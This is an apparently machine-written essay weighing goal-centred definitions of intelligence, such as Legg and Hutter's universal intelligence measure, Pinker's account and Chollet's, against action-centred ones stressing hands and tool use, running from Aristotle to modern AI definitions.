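# Is intelligence planning towards goals or the ability to act in the world?

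## The question and the distinctions it needs

Intelligence is something that clever people, clever animals and perhaps some computer programs share, but no definition of it is accepted by everyone. Many definitions treat it as the ability to choose well, which means setting a goal, working out how to reach it, and still reaching it when something goes wrong. Others treat it as the ability to act, which means moving about, handling things, and making and using tools. A healthy adult usually has both abilities, but a being that can think may lack hands, tools, or any means of acting at all.

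The dispute goes back to the Greeks. In the fifth century BC, the philosopher Anaxagoras held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle reported this view in *On the Parts of Animals* and rejected it. He thought humans have hands because they are the most intelligent animals.

Aristotle argues that a hand is an instrument, and that nature, like a sensible person, gives instruments to those who can use them. It is better to give a flute to someone who already plays than to teach someone who merely owns one, because the skill is greater than the flute and one should add the lesser to the greater. Since nature always brings about the best that is possible, he concludes that intelligence came first and hands followed. The gift was a hand in particular because the most intelligent animal would put the most instruments to use, and a hand amounts to many, being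 "an instrument for further instruments". In the translation given in *The Special Significance of the Hand*, he then compares other animals to people who must sleep in their sandals, because each has one weapon and can never take it off. A hand can be a claw, hoof, horn, spear or sword because it can take hold of any of them.

The flute analogy shows what a prudent giver would do, so it applies to hands only if nature is one. Without that premise, a creature could come by a flute first and then learn to play it. W. Ogle, in the introduction to his 1882 translation of Aristotle, has an ancient materialist tell this story about hands: among millions of possibilities, some animal chanced to develop a hand, used it, and so became intelligent. Aristotle's answer to such stories was that chance is irregular, whereas an olive's seed reliably produces an olive. But heredity explains that regularity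 without a prudent giver. Present-day evidence on hands and brains is a better guide to which came first.

Aristotle was closer to Anaxagoras than the slogans suggest. Shortly before the passage on hands, he attributes the lower intelligence of children and dwarf-like animals to their bodily build, saying that their "psychical principle is corporeal, and much impeded in its motions". According to a note in *Of God and His Creatures*, an annotated translation of Thomas Aquinas, Aristotle elsewhere calls man the cleverest animal because he is the most sensitive to touch. Aristotle accepted that the body affects the mind, but denied that hands were the cause of human intelligence.

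Both men were explaining what caused human intelligence, and neither defined it. People can agree completely on the cause and still disagree about what intelligence is. For Anaxagoras, the lack of a definition may be due to missing text, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaxagoras* (2007) only twenty-two fragments of his book survive, 118 lines in all. In them, mind controls everything that has a soul, but there is no analysis of thinking. Aristotle knew how to ask for a definition, because in *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul, he sets out to find the most general possible definition of soul. But in the passage on hands he assumes that humans are the most intelligent animals and asks only why. The nearest he comes to a definition is the remark about the animal that *would* put the most instruments to use, and the "would" leaves open whether an animal without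 instruments could be just as intelligent.

### Two kinds of definition

Suppose a woman drops her house key through the grating of a drain. Getting it back is her *goal*, the outcome that counts as success for her. She considers lifting the grating, calling a locksmith, or fishing the key out with a bent wire, and works out roughly how each would go before trying any of them. This is *planning*, which means comparing possible courses of action, using a model of their results, before taking one. The grating has rusted shut and it is getting dark. These are *adverse conditions*, which include obstacles, disturbances, opponents, missing knowledge, and scarce time or resources, whenever they make the first or easiest course of action fail.

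So she straightens a coat hanger and fishes for the key. She is an *agent*, which is anything that receives inputs from its surroundings and returns outputs that can change them, such as a person, a crow or a chess program. Her hand is an *effector*, a physical part that acts on things, like a beak, a trunk or a robot arm. The wire is a *tool*, a detached object that an agent holds or directs to change something else. She cannot see the key, so she feels for it through the wire and shifts her grip when it slips. This involves *embodiment*, which means having a physical body whose sensing and movement take part in what the agent does. An agent's *output channel* is the set of different things it can do, by limb, voice, text or electrical signal, so hers includes shouting for a neighbour.

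On a *goal-centred definition*, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals by choosing well among possible actions. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for instance, define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, her intelligence lies in her choice of actions, and she would have shown just as much of it by staying indoors and talking a neighbour through the job by telephone.

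An *action-centred definition* treats intelligence as skilled physical engagement with the world, including the use of tools. Under this definition, if the neighbour did the fishing, the neighbour did the intelligent part. Its defenders often cite Rodney Brooks's robots, which moved about a room without consulting a central model of it. The Marginalian's *Ways of Being* (2023) quotes the artist James Bridle, who leans towards this view in speaking of many ways of "doing" intelligence. But Bridle's list includes neurological and social ways, so "doing" there covers much more than handling things.

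People often treat planning towards goals and the ability to act in the world as one idea, although they are very different. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam offer a plausible explanation in *What is intelligent life?*. In humans, skilled tool use is a good sign of impulse control, numeracy and an understanding of other minds, because these abilities develop together as children grow up. Humans are also unusually good planners, so someone who looked only at people could rank them in much the same order using either definition. We can't infer from a sea otter's tool use that it has these other abilities, and we would have to study its planning separately to learn whether it plans ahead. Desmond and Haslam also argue that "intelligence" is a label humans have given to a set of independent traits that helped their ancestors thrive. If they are right, no discovery will show that one definition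 is the true one, though one could still be more useful than the other.

### What "intelligence needs action" can mean

People who say that intelligence needs action may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The *constitutive claim* is that intelligence consists in action, so a potter's intelligence is nothing more than her skilled handling of clay. The *causal claim* is that intelligence arises through action, so a child who had never handled anything would not grow up intelligent. Anaxagoras's remark about hands is a version of this claim. The *evidential claim* is that only action shows intelligence. For example, if two pupils stay silent, their teacher cannot tell which of them has solved the sum.

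Intelligence might depend on action the way a pot depends on a kiln, which is needed to make the pot but not to keep it in existence. If someone built up her understanding through years of handling things and then lost the use of her limbs, she could keep all of it on the causal claim, but might lose it on the constitutive claim. A study which found that infants learn by grasping would therefore support the causal claim, but would be little evidence for or against the constitutive one.

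The evidential claim concerns observers. One of the silent pupils may well have solved the sum, whether or not the teacher can find out. Action can also mislead an observer. Some Californian ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent from the snakes, and people who hear of this tend to call it clever. They don't call the same squirrel clever when it freezes in front of a car, although, as Desmond and Haslam point out, freezing is a time-tested way of escaping the notice of predators that react to movement. Both judgments depend heavily on what the observer expected.

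A carpenter is still intelligent when she is asleep, so the constitutive claim is much more plausible if it means that intelligence consists in being *able* to act skilfully, whether or not one is acting now. Its defenders then have to explain what "able" means.

### Four senses of "able to act"

The ability to act, in its weakest sense, means having any output. A chess program that returns its moves as text can act in this sense, and so can a prisoner tapping on a pipe.

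It can also mean having a body. The chess program runs on a physical machine, but the machine's sensing and movement play no part in its chess, so it lacks embodiment as defined above. Requiring embodiment in this sense is easy to confuse with requiring a body to sustain thought. Aristotle says in *On the Soul* (*De Anima*) that if thinking is a form of imagination, or impossible without imagination, then it requires a body "as a condition of its existence". The body would then support thought, much as a blood supply supports the brain, but it would not follow that thinkers have to move.

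A more demanding sense requires parts that can grip, turn and carry objects, such as hands, a beak or a trunk. A wheeled robot with a camera and no arm has a body and can move around freely, but it cannot pick anything up.

The most demanding sense requires using or making tools. Many animals have body parts that could hold a stick but never hold one. Making a tool requires more than using one, since the maker has to alter an object before it is useful. These senses do not form a strict order, because an agent can either hold a tool or direct it. For example, a man who tells a voice-controlled heater to warm the room directs a tool without touching it.

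Much confusion comes from treating an agent without hands as if it had no outputs. An agent with no limbs or speech that can only answer yes or no can still distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities with n answers. Twenty answers pick out one sequence from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is enough to select a word from a large dictionary. With more answers, the agent could dictate a letter or direct someone else's hands. A being with only one possible output, or none, can distinguish only 1ⁿ = 1 possibility, however many turns it takes. Strictly speaking, such a being is not an agent, since nothing it does can change its surroundings.

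An agent that can only answer yes or no has a narrow channel for acting, while a wholly inert being has none, so an argument about one does not carry over to the other. If a handless animal can solve hard problems, then intelligence does not require hands, though it may still need some way of acting. Likewise, the claim that a wholly inert mind is incoherent gives no reason to think that hands matter.

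### What makes one definition better than another

Definitions of intelligence are worth comparing even if intelligence is partly a label, as Desmond and Haslam argue, because a label can serve its purpose well or badly. Four tests show how well each definition does this.

One test of a definition is whether it fits *ordinary use*. A definition that counted doorstops as intelligent but not toddlers or border collies would be describing something other than intelligence. But ordinary use is a loose guide. Burton (2018), in *What Is Intelligence?*, observes that Westerners think mainly of analytical skills, whereas a close-knit hunter-gatherer society might think of foraging or of social skills and responsibilities. He adds that in the West the emphasis has moved from language towards analysis. So the test should carry weight mainly in cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

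A definition should also *apply across species and machines*, and this is where human bias distorts definitions most. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* criticises researchers for setting animals tasks that favour human strengths, such as hand-eye coordination. A definition that required hands would make that bias permanent. But a definition can also be so broad that it departs somewhat from ordinary use. Burton takes intelligence to be whatever set of faculties lets a creature respond to environmental pressures and avoid danger and distress, and accepts that plants then have it.

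A definition should also make intelligence *measurable*, by telling people what to look for so that two observers who follow it get the same answer. Desmond and Haslam doubt that intelligence can meet this standard, because observers call a creature intelligent when it surprises them and stop once they are used to what it does. They mention *Portia*, a genus of jumping spider that can plan a complicated route to its prey and follow it even after the prey has dropped out of sight. Theirs is a fair point about the word "intelligent", but an experimenter can still check whether the spider keeps to its route when the prey is hidden, however little she expected of spiders. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how discussions of AI progress often assume that all intelligent beings can be roughly ranked from less to more intelligent, with humans as an important benchmark.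 A definition could yield measurements without such a ranking, just as an optician can test near and distant sight without adding the results together.

The last test is *explanatory use*, whether a definition helps anyone understand why one agent succeeds where another fails. Aristotle wanted this from definitions in general. According to *Preexplanatory and Explanatory Strategies in Aristotle's Study of Animals*, he thought science first establishes the facts, then defines the things and explains the facts about them. For example, a lunar eclipse can be defined as the moon's loss of light because the earth has come between it and the sun. This definition covers both what an eclipse is and why it happens. Definitions of intelligence often fail this test. If intelligence is getting results, then "she got the key back because she is intelligent" means only that she got it back because she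 is someone who gets things back. Her comparison of the wire with the locksmith would help explain her success, as would her feel for a key she could not see.

The tests can conflict. The number of tools an animal uses is easy to measure, but it is useless for comparing animals that can't hold one. How much weight each test should get depends partly on what the definition is for. Someone comparing species can accept a definition that moves well away from ordinary usage, as zoologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish.

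## Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

Goal-centred definitions are common among researchers who study intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

They then identified three features that recurred in the list. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and surroundings. They combined these features into their own definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

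Legg and Hutter gave no count of how many definitions had each feature, and some entries fit badly. The psychologist Lewis Terman's entry, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", mentions neither goals nor surroundings. In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reply that Terman only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. They add that reasoning, planning and similar abilities help an agent succeed, so a definition in terms of success already covers them. That is a reasonable way to tidy up the list, but it is their choice and doesn't follow from the list itself.

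None of the 71 definitions mentions hands or tools. The closest is Merriam-Webster's, which includes the ability to apply knowledge "to manipulate one's environment". But Legg and Hutter had no category for zoologists or archaeologists, who would be more likely to think of tools, so the omission is only weak evidence against action-centred definitions.

### McCarthy's definition and Sutton's question

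John McCarthy, a founder of the field of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This leaves out the physical part of that ability. Suppose a tall man and a short man each want a jar from a high shelf. The tall man can reach it, but his height is not computational, so it doesn't count as intelligence. If the short man thinks of fetching a chair, that thinking counts. So does any computing he does to keep his balance as he climbs onto the chair, but the rest of the climb doesn't.

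*On the definition of intelligence* (2020) quotes McCarthy's admission that "we cannot yet characterize in general" which procedures we want to call intelligent. So under his definition we judge intelligence by how an agent chooses, but he doesn't specify which ways of choosing are intelligent.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton raised the concern that if intelligence is about achieving goals, we need to know when something has a goal. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm, but it is unclear whether it has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees or is just a switch.

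Sutton took his account of what it means to have a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, notes on Sutton's 2016 essay, whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it. A resident does best to think of a thermostat as aiming at a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. According to Sutton's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), a system has a goal if thinking about the results it brings about is more useful than thinking about its inner workings.

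One objection is that this makes intelligence depend on the observer. A being that could track every neuron in a woman's brain might never need to mention her goals, but it would be odd if she were less intelligent whenever such a being observed her. Sutton's defenders could reply that a being that thought only about neurons would not notice that she would have got her key back some other way if the wire had snapped, or that someone with a different brain could have been trying to get the same key. William James and, later, Steven Pinker made this ability to reach the same end in a new way central to their accounts of intelligence. On this view, the goal is a pattern in what she would do, and the observer's stance only makes the pattern easy to see.

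### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter avoid Sutton's question by having the examiner supply the goal. In *Universal Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends an *action*, a symbol from a fixed list such as "left", "right", "up" and "down". The environment sends back an *observation* and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the agent's situation is. In one example, the observation "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3.

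The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. This still allows for many different tasks, because an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. Similarly, an animal trainer can't explain a trick to a dog but can give it a biscuit when it gets the trick right.

An agent's score is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The Greek letter π (pi) stands for the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ (mu), is a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best simple agent always guesses one head, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each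 right a quarter of the time. A better agent would also keep count and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π is expected to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter fix one idealised computer in advance and call it the *reference machine*.

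The term 2^(−K(μ)) is an environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. We multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight. Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that has capped rewards and probabilities a computer could work out. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people say 10 when asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, and an examiner marks them right. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1 to 4, and gives 58 when k is 5. An agent that tended to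 expect 58 would do badly in most simple environments.

The score also depends on *expected* reward, which limits how much an agent can gain from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" for each, handing over the note only if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person is saying yes every time, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone not smart enough to notice the pattern might say no and live, despite making the worse choice. But his overall score would be low, because he would lose out in the many simpler environments where saying yes keeps earning rewards.

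### A toy case

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets a perfect score in the first and zero in the others. A generalist scores 0.8 in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
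| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.7** |

The generalist wins by 0.7 to 0.5, although the specialist beats it in the environment that matters most. But a generalist that scored 0.5 in all three environments would total about 0.44 and lose. If the specialist's one good environment had been the third, its total would have been only 0.125.

These weights are only illustrative, because K cannot be computed. No program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment, so nobody can calculate a real agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that they are defining intelligence, not offering a test for it. They say a test could approximate the score by trying an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. The formula therefore fails the requirement that a definition should tell two observers how to get the same answer, though an approximation might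 meet it.

Legg and Hutter make the same comparison between a real specialist, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and a very simple learner. The learner keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. It would lose every game of chess, but it gets the higher score because it can pick up basic regularities almost anywhere, and Deep Blue can't. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

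Many people will object to ranking a lookup table of past rewards above Deep Blue. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) describe a similar case, the "Fragile Genius", a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. Most people would call him highly intelligent, and Crosby and Shevlin think most of us are a bit like him, since we would struggle without the society around us. But this judgment doesn't transfer well to Deep Blue, which had no comparable ability to learn. The composer had to learn instruments, notation and other people's music to write a symphony, so he would probably learn a good deal in many of Legg and Hutter's environments too.

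Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes two further complaints about definitions of this kind. The first is that they are too broad, because bacteria and tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing) adapt to their surroundings very well. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as survival, and Legg and Hutter joke that by that standard bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. The objection is weaker against their formula, because a tardigrade survives freezing through its chemistry, which would not help it learn to predict flips of a biased coin.

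Chen's other complaint is that such definitions neglect planning for the future. Legg and Hutter answer this directly with the example of a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, for a small reward now, or climb, for no reward now and a larger one when it slides down on the next turn. Over the first two turns, resting earns about 0.05 in total, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, so it scores lower than one that looks two steps ahead and climbs. Although the formula has no term for planning, agents that plan score higher wherever planning increases reward.

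Chen also raises a more awkward problem, which is that people want different things. A child who doesn't like marshmallows will do badly in an experiment that rewards her with marshmallows, and someone playing a puzzle game may care more about having fun than about the score. In Legg and Hutter's framework the agent's goal is reward by definition, so an agent that isn't interested in the reward looks the same as one that isn't intelligent enough to get it.

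### What the measure assumes about action

The formula does require action in the weakest sense, which is that the agent must have some output. An agent with only one available action has nothing to choose, so it can't do better or worse than any other agent in the same position. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal, or no wish to affect anything, might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Those are reasons not to try to measure it, but they don't show that it is impossible, so they support at most the evidential claim about action, not the constitutive one.

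Legg and Hutter also think that an intelligence test should let the agent's answers affect what happens next. They criticise tests that only involve predicting the next letter in a sequence such as a, d, g, j, because, they argue, success in the real world requires "more than an insightful spectator". But this doesn't require a body, since a person playing chess by post affects what happens next just by sending a few letters and numbers.

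This is why hands have no special role in the measure. An action is just a symbol, and "left" could stand for a step, a turn of a robot's wrist or a word on a screen. The agent π is only a rule for choosing actions, so arms, legs and tools all belong to the environment. If the woman at the drain sprained her wrist, she would be the same agent in a harder environment.

Manual skill can still count under Legg and Hutter's measure. When she feels the wire slip and shifts it slightly to the left, she is making a choice in response to an observation, and that can count as readily as her earlier decision not to call a locksmith. The strength of her grip and the length of her arm do not count. The measure therefore leaves out less of what an action-centred definition values than one might expect, but it gives the physical side of the skill no special status.

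### Predicting and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines and hamster muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent, whatever it is made of. The stock market predicts in the narrow domain of share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers in the narrow domain of chess, by bringing about positions in which it has won.

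Predictions are relatively easy to score. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue. If a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what actually happened, she does best by exaggerating. Her average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if she says 80% (the supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term) and 0.8 if she says 100%. If her score is instead the logarithm of that probability, she does best on average by giving her true estimate, because saying 100% and being wrong gives her a score of minus infinity. So two good forecasters with the same information will tend to agree.

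Two agents that are good at steering may not agree at all, because they may want different outcomes. Generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares roughly summarise a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern as saying that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*, which records how much it values each outcome. Evidence can show that the probabilities were wrong, but not that the utility function was.

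Critics have called this account vague, saying that "predicting" and "steering" are loose enough to cover whatever computers already do. That seems unfair to "predicting", which has an exact scoring rule, but fairer to "steering", which has no agreed unit. The definition also doesn't say how many goals or environments an agent has to handle. Legg and Hutter's V and their weights could fill this gap, but then the measure of steering would come from their formula rather than from this definition. It is also unclear how the definition should treat an agent's means, since an unintelligent person with a fortune or an army can steer a great deal.

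The other criticism is that being able to predict something doesn't mean being able to steer it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but can't clear the traffic. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares needed to prove that any very intelligent system will try to shape the world, but instead assumed it by including steering in their definition of intelligence.

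Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction requires steering. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments, and may realise halfway through that she needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. The reviewer answers that this only shows a system that can't run experiments will miss some predictions. A weather model that could run them would be more accurate, but it still wouldn't control the weather.

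I think the two sides mean different things by "steering", and once that is clear there is less to argue about.

In a weak sense, steering is just choosing which thought to pursue, which requires no hands, tools or influence over anyone. Directing a market is steering in a much stronger sense and takes plenty of resources and influence. The economist steers in the weak sense whenever she works out a problem, so she isn't a counterexample to a definition of intelligence that requires only that. But steering her own thoughts doesn't imply that she will try to run the economy, so the weak sense can't support conclusions about what intelligent systems will do to the world.

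There is still good reason to include more than prediction in the definition. Someone might foresee that she will miss her train and still stay in the café. Chen finds that definitions based on prediction alone don't adequately explain how predictions connect with behaviour and its benefits, and so defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This definition is close to predicting and steering, and it has the same ambiguity, since what a person can gain from a prediction depends partly on the resources available to her.

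### Does the score depend on the machine?

The most serious technical objection to Legg and Hutter's formula is that its weights depend on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine can be longer on another. Suppose that on a different machine the three environments in the toy case had complexities of 1, 4 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.03125. The specialist would still get 0.5, but the generalist would now get 0.475 and lose, even though neither agent had changed.

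Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. One machine can imitate another by running a translation program, so switching machines can add at most the length of that program to any environment's complexity. They expected this length to be small for reasonable machines. But even a 10-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

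In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which an agent following that rule gets very close to the highest possible score. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that gives the agent high reward as long as it follows the rule, and no further reward once it departs from it. They also showed that an agent which is optimal according to one machine can score close to the minimum according to another. They concluded that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is entirely subjective.

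One can reply that such a machine is contrived. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only very simple reference machines, and they thought that natural choices would not much affect the ranking of their simple example agents. This is plausible for extreme cases, since an agent that notices patterns should beat one that acts at random on any machine that wasn't rigged. But "natural" has no exact definition here, and Legg and Hutter admitted that they had no elegant solution. For agents that are good at different things, such as a crow and a dolphin, the ranking could easily depend on which environments we call simple.

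In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett raises the more basic objection that software has no level of intelligence of its own, because what a program does depends on the hardware that runs it. The same string of bits could play chess on one machine and produce gibberish on another. He calls the opposite view *computational dualism*, because it separates software from hardware much as Descartes separated the mind from the body. In his own theory, the thinking system is part of the environment rather than a disembodied rule that sends messages to it.

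Bennett is right about programs considered on their own. But Legg and Hutter's π describes how a system behaves, and a laptop running a chess program behaves in a definite way. They can score the laptop and program together without scoring the program alone. Someone must still decide what counts as part of the system. A weak arm might lower the score if the system includes the arm, but not if it includes only the part that chooses. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" limits the system to the part that chooses, and Bennett's argument shows that we set this limit ourselves rather than find it in the machine.

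Bennett's objection gives little support to the view that intelligence needs hands. It shows that a thinking system has to be physical and somehow connected to its surroundings, and a desktop computer with a screen and keyboard meets both conditions.

### Should learning count for more than skill?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that being good at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge beforehand or giving it enormous amounts of training data. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. If two people play chess equally well, but one has played 50 games and the other 50,000, Chollet would normally consider the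 first more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter's formula partly accounts for this. It counts rewards from the first turn, so an agent that takes a long time to learn misses out on some of them. And because the formula covers so many environments, nobody could prepare an agent for them all with ordinary training. But it doesn't lower an agent's score for knowledge the agent had at the start. The extreme case is a gigantic table that lists a good action for every situation. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how such a machine works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

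They take a similar view of computing power. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about brain size, but it doesn't settle Chollet's point about experience. We tend to think better of a pupil who understands after one example than of one who needs a hundred, even if they end up with the same mark.

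Chollet's definition also has problems. Chen points out that children learn many things faster than adults do, so the definition might imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet could reply that a fair comparison has to allow for what each already knows, though measuring everything an adult has learned is very hard. Chen also describes a student who learns 90% of a subject quickly and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster over the last 10%. Which of them learns more efficiently depends on how much of the subject we want them to learn.

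The best choice may depend on what one wants to know. Someone hiring a surgeon for tomorrow should care about present skill, however it was acquired, while someone choosing an apprentice should care more about learning. Chollet's proposal changes what we measure about an agent's pursuit of goals, but it still defines intelligence in terms of goals, because a skill is an ability to succeed at some task. It also gives no special role to physical manipulation. A pupil who learns algebra from three examples has learned efficiently whether she writes her answers or dictates them.

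## Planning, and what adverse conditions add

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever and never go round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs over it or finds another way to her. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on luck, while Romeo keeps the same goal and changes his path as often as he needs to.

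James also describes air bubbles rising through water. If an upturned jar of water blocks them, they collect under the glass and stay there. A frog in the jar also swims up and hits the glass, but then it explores, swims back down and comes out under the rim. This is harder than it looks, because the frog has to move away from the air to reach it.

James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". A mark is a sign that observers use to recognise something, so this is a version of the evidential claim. In a lecture published as *How the Mind Works* (2001), the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker instead takes James to be defining intelligence as the pursuit of goals by means of inference.

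James's own evidence fits that definition badly. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres from frogs and found that they would often still swim down and out from under the glass. Other physiologists cut off a frog's head and put acid on its right knee. The frog wiped the acid off with its right foot, and when they amputated that foot, it often used the left one. If finding a new means requires inference, then a frog's spinal cord can infer. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James discusses, argued that the headless frog acts for a purpose, because a trigger that fires one barrel of a shotgun doesn't fire the other when the first is empty.

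But a simpler explanation is that the nerves set off the left leg whenever the stinging goes on long enough. James left open whether Pflüger and Lewes were right. Either way, an animal that gets round an obstacle is unlike an iron filing, but it may not have planned anything.

### Pinker's definition

Pinker's 1997 book, also called *How the Mind Works*, includes obstacles in its definition of intelligence. *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, gives that definition as the ability to reach goals "in the face of obstacles" by making decisions that follow rational, or "truth-obeying", rules.

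Each part of this definition excludes something. Without the part about goals, Pinker joked, we could give a toadstool a genius award for sitting exactly where it is. The part about obstacles excludes the filings, and the part about rational rules excludes luck. If a storm blew down the wall, Romeo would reach Juliet without showing any intelligence.

William Rapaport's *Discussion Review* (2000) of Pinker's book points out that a later chapter refers instead to the "pursuit of" goals in the face of obstacles, which is weaker than the ability to attain them. Under the weaker wording, a good chess player who loses to the world champion can still count as intelligent. But taken alone, it also includes a fly that batters itself against a window, because the fly is pursuing something in the face of an obstacle.

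In another chapter, part of which appears in *A Cognitive Scientist's Perspective on Knowledge and Reasoning*, Pinker describes intelligence as using knowledge of how things work to attain goals in the face of obstacles. He says that making and using tools is an application of knowledge about causes and effects, so for him tool use is a use of intelligence rather than part of what intelligence is. He mentions upright posture and precise handling, but says that humans are unusual because of their behaviour and the mental programs behind it.

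Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, suggests that intelligence could fairly be defined as working out new, accurate beliefs from old ones while pursuing a goal. Unlike his earlier definition, this one doesn't mention obstacles. He made the remark in passing while defending the idea that thinking is computation, so he may not have changed his mind. Still, the omission raises the question of what obstacles added to the definition.

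### How planning works

Suppose a postwoman has to take a parcel to a farm across a river. To plan the trip, she needs to know her goal and her *current state*, which is where she is now. She also needs a *model of her actions*, such as a map, to work out where each road would take her. She *searches* by tracing routes on the map and *chooses* the one that looks best. On the way, she *monitors* the trip by checking for the landmarks she expects. If one is missing, she *replans* from where she is.

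Searching takes the most work in planning. If every junction offers three roads and the farm is ten junctions away, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible routes. Nobody traces them all, so a practical planner needs a way to decide which to try.

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which used a method they called *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out an important difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new, smaller goal.

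Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, which his car can reduce. But the car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one. The difference is now one of communication, so he looks for a telephone to call them.

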